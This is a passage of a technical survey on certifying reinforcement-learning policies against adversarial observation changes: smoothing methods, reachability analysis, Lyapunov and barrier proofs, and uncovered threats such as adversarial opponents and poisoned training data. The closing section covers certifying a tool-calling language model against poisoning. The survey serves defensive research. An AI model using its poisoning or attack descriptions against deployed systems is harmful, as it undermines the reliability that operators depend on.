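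The noise must also remain secret until the policy has used it. The theorem lets the attacker see all past noise, but an attacker who could predict the next draw could choose a disturbance to cancel or reinforce it. The guarantee would not hold for a policy that uses a predictable random-number generator.

The estimate of p comes from test episodes, usually in a simulator. If the real environment is harder than the simulator, p is too high, and the attack can magnify the error. Suppose the policy succeeds in 99% of simulated episodes but only 95% of real ones. With B = σ, the certified success rate would be 91%, but the true guarantee would be 74%. The theorem holds for any environment, as long as the policy is tested and used in the same one. Collecting 10,000 episodes on a physical robot would avoid the simulator but could take months.

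Finally, the guarantee is an average over the noise, the starting conditions and any randomness in the environment. With a guaranteed success rate of 91%, an attacker could still cause up to 9% of episodes to fail, and these may all begin from the same difficult position. A bound on the average return likewise permits rare disasters if the other episodes go well. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore replaces the average return with a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes.

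## Training smoothed policies and widening the return certificate

A return certificate is usually lower than the return the policy earns with noise and no attacker, and many policies play badly with noise. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) smoothed ordinary Q-networks without retraining them. In Pong at σ = 0.1, the average score fell from the maximum of 21 to −20.8, almost the lowest possible.

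Training against attacks did not prevent this. Policies trained with three robust methods, including RADIAL-RL and Zhang and colleagues' penalty, all scored −21 in Pong once smoothed. All three scored 22.2 in Freeway, and attacks hardly changed that score. The noise had probably made the policies repeat one action regardless of what was on the screen.

The comparison mainly shows what happens when smoothed policies are not trained on noisy observations. Sun and colleagues treat these scores as typical of earlier smoothed policies, but Kumar and colleagues had trained theirs on noisy observations.

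### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of the Q-network

For policies that choose from a list of actions, Sun and colleagues adapted denoised smoothing. Their method, S-DQN, takes a trained Q-network, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains a denoiser in front of it to minimise

λ₁ × (squared difference between denoised and clean frame) + λ₂ × (Q-learning error).

The Q-learning error compares the Q-value of the chosen action with the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. S-DQN computes the chosen action's Q-value from the denoised frame and the next state's Q-value from a clean one. This trains the denoiser to preserve details that affect the Q-values, such as the position of a small ball, even if they contribute little to the difference between the denoised and clean frames.

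The table shows clean scores for the same ordinary Q-network in each setting.

| Game | σ | Without noise | Smoothed, no retraining | S-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.1 | 21 | −20.8 | 20.4 |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 34 | 22.2 | 34 |
| RoadRunner | 0.05 | 48,320 | 29,640 | 47,480 |

The policies that Sun and colleagues trained without the denoiser scored −21, 0 and 960 in the three games. Even with the denoiser, raising the noise level σ from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered the Freeway score from 34 to 26.4.

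S-DQN takes the action that wins the most votes over several noisy copies of the observation. The ordinary smoothing theorem then gives a per-step certificate from the vote shares, without needing the range of the Q-values. Five copies were enough for good play in Pong and took 0.009 seconds per step, compared with 0.115 seconds for 100 copies. With 100 copies, an S-DQN built on RADIAL-RL had an average certified radius of 0.113 in Freeway. Sampling error alone limits the radius to about 0.116 in that setting.

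Sun and colleagues also found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of smoothed policies. A standard attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lowered S-DQN's Freeway score only from 34 to 32, but an attack that accounted for the noise and the denoiser lowered it to 6.6.

### S-PPO: taking the median action

S-PPO handles continuous actions and builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm whose policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the action. S-PPO runs the network on several noisy copies of the observation and takes the median of each output, during both training and deployment. A median is less sensitive than an average to a few extreme outputs.

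The median also gives a per-step certificate. Under a disturbance of size ε, each part of the median action stays between two percentiles of its undisturbed values:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

At σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The certificate is useful if the network's outputs on noisy copies of its input lie close together, because even distant percentiles then correspond to similar actions.

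### Certified returns for S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues certify a percentile of the return from 1,000 noisy episodes, using the same formula as Wu and colleagues. Their proof assumes disturbances fixed in advance, but a theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for an adaptive adversary. The table compares the highest bound from any version of the new methods with the highest from policies smoothed without retraining.

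| Task | Disturbance per step (ℓ2) | Total over the episode | S-DQN or S-PPO | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 2.5σ | 18 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.005 | 2.5σ | 28 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.002 | 2σ | 29,400 | 15,197 |
| Walker | 0.01 | 1.6σ | 4,420 | 2,178 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 1.6σ | 2,661 | 1,473 |

The new training did not help every policy. In Hopper, the bounds were lower at every budget when S-PPO was combined with a robust training method called WocaR than when a WocaR policy was smoothed without retraining.

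The disturbances are also very small. An ℓ2 limit of 0.005 lets an attacker change one pixel by little more than one brightness level out of 255 at each step. The Atari episodes last 2,500 steps, so even this small limit adds up to 2.5 times the noise level.

The published RoadRunner bounds for larger disturbances are unreliable. At 0.005 per step, the total disturbance is 5σ, so a bound on the median return depends on the lowest 0.00003% of undisturbed episodes. A sample of 1,000 episodes gives almost no information about events that rare.

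These return bounds apply to a policy that uses one noisy copy per step, not to the voting policy that Sun and colleagues attacked. In Pong, using one copy lowered S-DQN's average clean score from 20.4 to 18.2.

### CAMP: widening the gap between actions

*CAMP in the Odyssey* trains the Q-network itself, with certification in mind. CAMP stands for certified-radius-maximising policy. If the best action's Q-value is well above the runner-up's, a small disturbance is less likely to change the action. CAMP therefore adds the penalty

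λ × max(0, η − (Q₁ − Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest Q-values on a noisy observation. The target gap η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current training batch.

Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP avoids this with two networks:

1. A reference network learns from noisy observations by ordinary Q-learning.
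2. A primary network learns to give each action the same relative preference as the reference network, while the penalty widens its gaps.
3. The reference network also checks that the action favoured by the penalty is really the better one.

For Atari games, the method fully trains the reference network, copies it to create the primary network, and then trains only the copy for another million steps.

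A wider gap does not guarantee a larger certified radius. Multiplying every Q-value by ten makes every gap ten times wider without changing the policy's actions. Copying the reference network's preferences discourages this inflation. The return certificate does not depend on the gap, because Kumar and colleagues' method computes it from 10,000 noisy episodes played after training.

The experiments compare CAMP with training on observations with added Gaussian noise and with NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights. The tasks are cart-pole, a simulated motorway, one-round Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. The Atari episodes stop after 250 frames, so a policy scores only about 4 in Freeway.

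*CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that CAMP achieved up to twice the certified return of the baselines. The doubling occurred on the cart-pole task, for policies that saw the last five observations, at σ = 0.4 and episode budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also did much better than the baselines on the motorway task. In the Atari games, its advantage over training with Gaussian noise was small.

The size of the improvement is uncertain even for the cart and pole. The Gaussian baseline's results did not match those Kumar and colleagues published for the same kind of training, possibly because of differences in software and settings. According to the instructions for rerunning the experiments, training can be highly unstable and its results may vary with the type of GPU. There is no experimental comparison with S-DQN.

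The measured Q-value gaps provide little support for the proposed mechanism. Over 10,000 cart-and-pole episodes, the smallest gap was zero for both baselines and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. The smallest gap in so many episodes may be a poor guide to typical decisions, but the paper treats it as the most important measure of robustness.

In most tasks, training took about twice as long as with Gaussian noise. Training on one-round Pong took 28 hours on an H100 GPU instead of 13.

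### ReCePS: bounding the change in the episodes

S-DQN, S-PPO and CAMP all certify against ℓ2 disturbances of the observations. Mu and colleagues developed ReCePS to cover other norms and attacks on actions. It treats an attack as a change in how likely each possible episode is, and measures that change with an f-divergence:

D = average of f(q/p) over undisturbed episodes.

Here p is the probability of an episode without the attack, q is its probability with the attack, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f suit different threat models.

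The attacker's budget and the smoothing noise set a limit, Dmax, on the divergence. ReCePS then looks for the lowest average return that any distribution of episodes within this limit could have. There are infinitely many such distributions, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search over two numbers, ν > 0 and η, for the highest value of

ν × (η − average of f*(η + Dmax − J/ν)).

J is the return of an undisturbed episode, and f* is the convex conjugate of f. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes, then calculate the bound from 10,000 new ones, allowing for sampling error.

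For ℓ2 disturbances, Mu and colleagues report higher bounds than Kumar and colleagues' method gives at larger budgets, especially in Freeway. They argue that ReCePS is always at least as good because it uses the returns directly instead of dividing them at thresholds.

Kumar and colleagues use a one-step game to show that their bound is tight, and the game extends to any set of return probabilities. If those probabilities are known exactly, no valid method that uses only the returns, the budget and σ can beat the bound. Such a method can therefore improve the certificate only by choosing better thresholds or handling sampling error better.

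For ℓ1 disturbances, ReCePS uses the total variation distance, the largest change an attack can make to the probability of any event. With Gaussian noise, an attacker with budget B can change a probability by at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. At B = σ this is 38 percentage points, so a 99% success rate cannot fall below about 61%.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem already covers the same attacks and guarantees 91%. The ℓ2 norm of a disturbance is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ2 certificate with budget B also covers every ℓ1 attack with budget B. The separate ℓ1 certificate therefore adds nothing when the noise is Gaussian.

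ReCePS also limits the number of actions an attacker can change during an episode, which is a new kind of guarantee. The policy takes an action other than its highest-ranked one with some probability, which makes the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from the policy's own randomness.

A simplified cart-and-pole example shows why this helps. Suppose the policy pushes the cart in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in the other direction with probability 0.2. If an attacker swaps these probabilities at one step, neither push becomes more than four times as likely. A failure that happens in 1% of episodes without an attack can therefore happen in at most 4% of episodes with one swap, and at most 16% with two.

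The certificate holds only if the attacker acts before the random choice, because someone who can change the final command to the motor can also override the randomness. The policy must also perform well while pushing the wrong way one time in five, which may be possible for a simple balancing task but dangerous for a car.

### Penalising variable returns

Because an average return can hide occasional disasters, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* adapts ReCePS to the exponential utility

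U = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × return)), with β below zero.

For β close to zero, U is approximately the average return plus β/2 times its variance. A more negative β gives low returns more weight. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average return of 1, but with β = −1 the second has a utility of 0.57.

The paper uses separate values of β for training and evaluation, so it can test whether training a policy to avoid risk also improves its certified average return. The experiments cover the cart and pole, a simulated spacecraft landing called Lunar Lander, and a machine that wears out and needs repairs.

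In all three tasks, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained to maximise average return, especially for larger attack budgets. But too much risk aversion was harmful. In Lunar Lander, the certified average return improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The machine task suggests an explanation. Wear increases from 0 to 10, an early repair costs 2, and a repair after breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. The paper argues that earlier repairs make the policy less sensitive to errors in the observed wear. But too much risk aversion makes the policy repair so early that its bound falls.

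The best β depends on the scale of the rewards, which was adjusted for each task in the experiments. The finding therefore supports tuning risk aversion for each task rather than adopting −0.7.

### Several agents acting together

Kumar and colleagues' theorem can also cover a team of agents if one joins their observations into one long observation and adds independent noise to each. The total disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of agents as well as the number of steps.

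Suppose a team with σ = 0.2 succeeds in 99% of 64-step episodes without an attack, and an attacker can disturb an agent's observation by up to 0.02 at every step. The guaranteed success rate is 94% if the attacker can reach only one agent and 77% if the attacker can reach four.

Per-step certificates for a team have to cover every agent's action, so the chance of at least one false certificate also grows with the number of agents. In 2023, Mu, Ruan and colleagues proposed a method for cooperative teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

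*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tested training for certified radius on teams of four simulated robots. The robots share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without collisions. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window showing obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal.

Ahmed first trained the policy against attacks, then added a penalty whenever an action's estimated certified radius was below 0.20. One version applied this penalty while the robots continued to learn from their own episodes. Another trained a new policy afterwards to imitate the existing one, using the existing policy's episodes. Success rate is the percentage of robots that reach their goals, and the worst result is the lowest success rate across 21 kinds and strengths of disturbance.

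| Training | Clean success | Worst success under attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Trained against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With radius penalty during learning | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| With radius penalty afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst in both success columns. Its radius was close to 0.22, the most that Ahmed's 500 votes could certify at σ = 0.1, which means its actions hardly changed under noise. Ahmed attributes the failure to the training data, which had no examples of the situations the new policy reached by making different moves from the old one.

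The clean success rates in the table are for policies acting without noise. Smoothing any of them at σ = 0.1 reduced clean success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy and uses the certified radius only to compare training methods. The certificate does not apply to the deployed policy, whose 77.5% success rate was measured only against the attacks tested.

For this task, rounding the observations is a simpler defence that could give a certificate without smoothing. Every number in a clean observation is 0 or 1, so rounding would exactly undo any attack that changed each number by less than 0.5. Ahmed deliberately excluded processing of the observations. Rounding would not help against false obstacles, which change a number from 0 to 1, but a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.207 does not cover those either.

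### Comparison of the methods

The costs in the table cover different parts of the work, because the papers do not measure them in the same way.

| Method | Attacks covered | Guaranteed quantity | Largest task tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN | ℓ2 changes to observations | Action at one step, or a percentile of the return | Atari games, 2,500 steps | About 12 hours to train the denoiser, plus 1,000 episodes for a return bound |
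| S-PPO | ℓ2 changes to observations | Range for the action at one step, or a percentile of the return | Simulated walking robots, 1,000 steps | 2 million training steps, plus 1,000 episodes for a return bound |
| CAMP | ℓ2 changes to observations, with an episode budget | Average return | Atari games, up to 250 frames | 20 to 30 GPU-hours of training per Atari game, plus 10,000 episodes |
| ReCePS | ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes to observations, or a limited number of changed actions | Average return | Freeway | 11,000 episodes, plus about 0.03 seconds per budget |
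| Exponential utility | ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes to observations | Utility that penalises variable returns | Lunar Lander | Two sets of noisy episodes and a search over two numbers |
| Radius penalty, Ahmed | ℓ2 changes to one robot's observation | One robot's action, only if the policy is smoothed | Four robots on an 8-by-8 grid | 50,000 extra training steps, plus 532 noisy copies per certificate |

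## Guarantees that use a model of the controlled system

Policy smoothing assumes nothing about the environment, so the guarantee from Kumar and colleagues must cover tasks in which nothing corrects small errors. A defender who knows the system's dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action) can prove that a policy corrects its own errors.

### A controller that corrects its mistakes

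Suppose the state is a single number x, the deviation from a target, and it changes according to

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

If the policy does nothing, the deviation grows by 20% at every step. The policy sees an observation that an attacker can shift by up to 0.1, and its action u is −0.9 times that observation. If e(t) is the attacker's shift, then

x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) − 0.9e(t).

At each step the policy removes 70% of the deviation, and the attacker adds at most 0.09. From a deviation of 1, the guaranteed bounds for the next three steps are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.15. The bounds keep falling towards a limit of 0.09/0.7, or about 0.129, and they hold however long the episode lasts. An attacker who always shifts the observation by 0.1 in the same direction drives the deviation to this limit, so the bound is tight. It also covers adaptive adversaries, because the argument does not depend on how the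 attacker chooses each shift.

A return certificate for the same attack would be useless because, with σ = 0.2, disturbances of 0.1 at each of 500 steps have a total ℓ2 norm of about 11σ.

The feedback has to be strong enough to shrink the existing deviation. If the action were only −0.2 times the observation, it would cancel the 20% growth but leave the existing deviation in place. The attacker could then add 0.02 to the deviation at every step, bringing it to 10 after 500 steps.

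Guarantees about observations leave out physical disturbances, but the calculation can include them too. If wind could move the state by another 0.05 at every step, the limit would rise from 0.129 to 0.2.

### Reachability analysis

When the controller is a neural network and the dynamics are nonlinear, no simple formula gives the limit. Reachability analysis instead computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. It usually checks a reach-avoid specification, which requires the system to reach a goal set and never enter an unsafe one. A basic forward analysis works as follows:

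1. Start with a set of possible initial states.
2. Calculate the range of observations that these states could produce.
3. Use bound propagation to calculate the range of actions that the network could choose.
4. Apply the dynamics to obtain a set that contains every possible next state.
5. Compare this set with the unsafe states, then repeat from step 2.

Each round starts from the previous round's overestimate, so errors can grow quickly. In the worked case, if x lies between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.99 and 0.99. Adding the two ranges as if they were independent puts the next state between −2.19 and 2.19, although the true limit is 0.39. The calculation allows a large positive state to occur together with a large positive action, a combination this policy never produces. After ten steps the computed limit exceeds 1,800, while the true one is about 0.129.

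Keeping the relationship between state and action avoids this. Substituting the formula for the action into the dynamics before calculating ranges gives exactly 0.39. For a neural network, linear relaxation preserves much of this relationship. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the network and the dynamics together, so its analysis also keeps relationships between time steps.

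Exact sets avoid overestimates, but *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that their complexity grows with the number of ReLUs whose input range includes zero. That number depends on the sizes of the initial set and the network, and on the number of steps.

Another approach works backwards from the unsafe states. It computes a set containing every state that might lead to them and checks that no initial state belongs to it. Proving that the system reaches its goal instead requires an underestimate that contains only states certain to reach it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis, so that neither has to cover the whole episode.

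### Emergency braking from camera images

A camera complicates reachability analysis because no formula gives the image for each state. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a generative network that produces images from the state, and verify the controller together with this network.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car's state consists of its distance from the obstacle and its speed. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and 20 times a second the controller chooses how hard to brake. They divided the initial states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each cell safe or find a crash.

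| Substitute for the camera | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier method ran on unspecified hardware, so its running time is not directly comparable. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells that the new method proved safe. Nearly all the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed, and the researchers estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

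The colour substitute has inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. The proof allows these conditions to change at every step within their stated ranges, so it covers an adversary who controls them, but not one who makes arbitrary changes to pixels. No proof connects the substitute to a real camera, and the researchers trained and tested it only on simulated images.

More accurate perception networks can also be harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network but only 10 for a larger attention network, whose average distance error was less than half the smaller network's.

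*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) identifies a further difficulty with wide cells, which produce a wide range of images and so lead to loose bounds on the controller's actions.

### Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis follows the system through time, so longer episodes take more computation. A Lyapunov function can prove stability for all future time, and checking it only requires looking at how the state changes from one moment to the next. The function assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. The state can then never leave a region where V is at most some constant c, called a level set.

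When disturbances continue, V cannot decrease to zero. In the worked case, if V is the size of the deviation, it decreases whenever it is above 0.129, because 0.3V + 0.09 is then less than V. The state therefore moves towards a small region around the target and stays there or arbitrarily close to it. Control theorists call such a system ultimately bounded.

Researchers often train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one to represent V. They then combine both networks and the dynamics into one calculation that outputs the rate of change of V. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use that verifier to prove that this rate is negative for every state in a shell c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. Every trajectory that starts in the shell then moves inward until it reaches the inner level set V = c₁, provided it cannot leave the region under study.

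In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) verified controllers for six simulated systems under physical disturbances. They limited how sharply V can curve, which gives tighter bounds for branch and bound. For four of the systems, the table gives the time needed to prove that V decreases.

| System | State variables | Disturbance allowed | Time on one GPU |
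|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Torque of up to 0.1 N m, plus friction | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Friction of about 0.02 N | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Wind acceleration of up to 0.003 m/s² | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Vertical force of up to 0.025 N | 9.5 hours |

The verified region covered 72% of the pendulum's state space but only 5.4% of the cart and pole's, even though the latter space already excluded tilts above 0.4 radians. The arm's controller had 32 hidden neurons, and the arm's joint angles had to stay within about 0.6 radians of the target.

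These guarantees concern forces on the system, but they also imply a small tolerance for observation errors. The cart's controller can change its force by up to 84 N for each unit of error in the observation, so an error of about 0.00025 could change the force by the full 0.02 N allowed. A proof that addressed observation errors directly might show that the controller tolerates larger ones. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering noisy measurements, but a filter would become part of the feedback loop and require a new proof.

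Larger regions take longer to verify. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a cart-and-pole controller whose verified region had more than 330 times the volume of the previous best. That region filled less than 1% of the range of states used in training, and the proof took 21 hours and assumed no disturbances. They could not verify a controller for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, so they simulated more than a million trajectories instead. All converged, but attacks could still find states at which V did not decrease.

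Most of these proofs assume that the controller receives the exact state. In output feedback, it receives only measurements and has to estimate the rest of the state. Yang and colleagues extended verified Lyapunov functions to output feedback in 2024. The proof then has to cover the estimate as well as the state, which can double the number of variables. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) also addresses controllers that act on uncertain estimates. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which usually calculates values on a grid of states.

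### Barrier functions

Many tasks require the system to avoid danger but not to settle at a target. A barrier function B is positive or zero in a safe set and negative outside it. If the dynamics and the policy keep B from falling below zero, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

In the worked case, suppose the safe set is every deviation up to 0.5, and let B = 0.5 − |x|. From the edge of this set, the next deviation is at most 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.24, so the system cannot leave the set.

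A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action keeps the state safe. A safety filter can use this function to correct the actions of an unverified policy. Suppose the observed deviation is 0.4, so the true one is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the policy proposes u = 0.1. The next deviation could be 0.7, so the filter changes the action to −0.1, the closest value that keeps every possible next state within the limit. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) argues that such checks guarantee nothing about the controller itself. A filter may also have to override a poor controller so often that the task fails.

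When a neural network represents B, a verifier must check the condition over the whole boundary of the safe set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the products in this condition with linear functions and verifies larger networks than earlier logic-based solvers could. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports improvements over existing methods, particularly for high-dimensional systems.

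A Lyapunov function that decreases only near the edge of a level set can also act as a barrier. Li and colleagues used this for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. They verified that V decreases everywhere in a very thin shell around the level set V ≤ 0.2, which a trajectory would have to cross to escape. The proof took 58 hours. It guarantees that the quadrotor stays in the region but not that it reaches the target.

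### How far an observation model may drift

Some policies rely on a model of how often a sensor gives each reading, but the sensor can become less accurate after deployment. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this model can change before a policy's expected return falls by a set amount.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the policy cannot see the state directly. The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. The threat model lets each of these probabilities change by up to δ, except that probabilities of zero must stay zero.

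The worst-case loss never decreases as δ grows, so the method can find the largest acceptable δ by binary search between 0 and 1, calculating the worst-case loss at each midpoint. In one version the changed model stays fixed throughout the episode, while in the adaptive version it can depend on past actions and observations. The adaptive version is easier to compute because the worst case can be chosen separately at each point in the policy's memory.

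The table shows the largest change that keeps the adaptive worst-case loss within 5% or 25%.

| Task | 5% loss | 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger: listen, then choose a door | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
| RockSample: find valuable rocks on a 5-by-5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |
| Baby: decide when to feed a crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |

In the standard Tiger problem, listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time, and the penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one. Lowering the accuracy of listening to about 84.7% is enough to reduce the value by 5%. In RockSample, even completely unreliable observations would reduce the value by only about 35%.

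Letting the changes depend on history often made little difference. For a simplified rover that has to judge whether sand is passable, the acceptable change for a 10% loss was 0.1006 in this adaptive version and 0.1078 in the fixed version. The largest adaptive calculation, for a RockSample task with 16,385 states, took 31 minutes. The fixed version took about three and a half hours for 6,273 states and ran out of memory on some much smaller Tiger problems.

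The method can also compare designs. One factory policy relied on an inspection machine with 99% accuracy, while another was designed for one with about 90% accuracy. Both initially accepted about one faulty part in 100, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error.

### The price of a model

All these guarantees depend on the model being right. If the true growth factor in the worked case were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the limit would rise from 0.129 to 0.15. At 1.9 the policy would no longer reduce the deviation, so no limit would exist. Designers can include a range of possible models in the proof, but a wider range makes the proof harder.

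Some benchmarks use a learned model of the dynamics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which tools try to verify the stability of a quadrotor whose dynamics are modelled by a small neural network. A proof of stability applies to that network, and to a real quadrotor only if the two behave alike or the proof allows for the difference.

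High-dimensional systems remain difficult to verify. The braking study divided each of two variables into 100 intervals. Doing the same for six variables would produce a trillion cells. Branch and bound avoids splitting every variable equally, but its running time still rises steeply, as in the robot arm example, which took 9.5 hours. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) states that exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions reach six to twelve state variables. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) also describes high-dimensional verification as a challenge for current tools.

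Someone must also define safety as a set of states. This is easy when a car must stop before an obstacle, but hard when it must drive considerately, or when people can recognise a goal only in an image.

### Combining smoothing with feedback

Very little work combines randomised smoothing with a feedback guarantee. The main example, *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), applies the idea to steering a vehicle. A smoothed network estimates properties of the vehicle's dynamics from an image. The smoothing certificate shows that an attack within a given radius cannot push the estimate outside a safe range. A conventional robust controller then works for every value in that range.

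The worked case could be handled the same way. If smoothing guaranteed that every estimate of the state was within 0.1 of the truth, feedback would keep the deviation below about 0.13. Longer episodes would weaken the guarantee only by raising the chance of a false certificate.

Knowing the dynamics could also strengthen policy smoothing. Suppose that, in the worked case, x starts at the target and the policy adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to each observation. Without an attack, x settles into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.19. Because the system is linear, the attack's effect on x, which never exceeds 0.129, adds to the effect of the noise. If x is below some limit with 99% probability at a given step without an attack, it stays below that limit with at least 95% probability under attack. This holds at step 50 and at step 50,000, whereas the general theorem guarantees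 practically nothing at step 500.

In a nonlinear system the two effects do not add, so a proof would need something like a Lyapunov function that allows for random noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so such a proof could usually limit only the probability of leaving a safe region.

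## Threats and policies that the certificates do not cover

The guarantees so far hold only when there is a limit on how far an attacker can shift an observation or how hard an outside force can push the system. Many attacks work in other ways. An opponent can play unexpected moves, a sticker can replace part of an image, and someone can tamper with the data before training. Many policies now also read text, and some write it, which makes Gaussian noise harder to apply.

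### Opponents who play by the rules

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat existing policies for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The new blocker won 86% of rounds without standing up. It collapsed into an odd pose on the ground, and the runner usually fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of rounds.

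A certificate against observation errors does not protect the runner here, because the runner's observations are all accurate. In policy smoothing terms, the attacker has used none of the perturbation budget. The opponent's behaviour is part of the environment, so a return certified against ordinary opponents does not apply to a new opponent.

Very strong policies have the same weakness. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions where it does not detect that a large ring of its stones is about to be captured. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

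Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published in 2024. Each stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won most games:

- 91% against a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the ring positions.
- 81% against a version trained over several rounds, each time against a new adversary.
- 78% against a program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

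Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring strategy. A certificate would have to bound the best result any opponent could achieve against the fixed policy. Exhaustive search can find that result in a small game, but Go has far too many positions for this.

### Changed dynamics and actions

Smoothing relies on noise that the defender adds. A robot can add noise to its camera image, but it cannot randomly vary the weight of its arm or the friction of the floor, so certificates for changed dynamics need a model of the system. The Lyapunov proofs in the previous section cover any force within a stated limit. For systems with a finite number of states, robust dynamic programming computes the worst-case return over a stated set of transition probabilities, and its guarantee holds only if the true probabilities stay within that set.

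Attacks that change a policy's actions are easier to handle, because the policy can randomise its own actions, as in ReCePS. For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues' proof would also work if the policy added Gaussian noise to each command and the total change to the commands over an episode were limited. As with ReCePS, the attacker would have to act before the policy adds its randomness.

### Poisoned training data

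An attacker who poisons the training data changes the policy itself, so a certificate has to cover every policy that the altered data could produce. *COPA* (Wu et al., 2022) does this for policies trained on recorded trajectories. It divides the trajectories into separate subsets, trains one policy on each, and takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing one trajectory affects one subset and therefore at most one vote.

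Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to push the cart left and 15 vote to push it right. Each poisoned trajectory can reduce the lead of 20 votes by at most two, so nine poisoned trajectories cannot change the action. COPA also bounds the return by searching the trajectories that remain possible when some actions can change, much as Wu and colleagues did earlier for attacks on observations. COPA's guarantees for the action and the return both assume clean observations at test time.

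In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied partitioning to a language model that chooses which external tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 subsets and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The median certified radius across test requests was 249 poisoned examples, almost the maximum possible with 500 votes.

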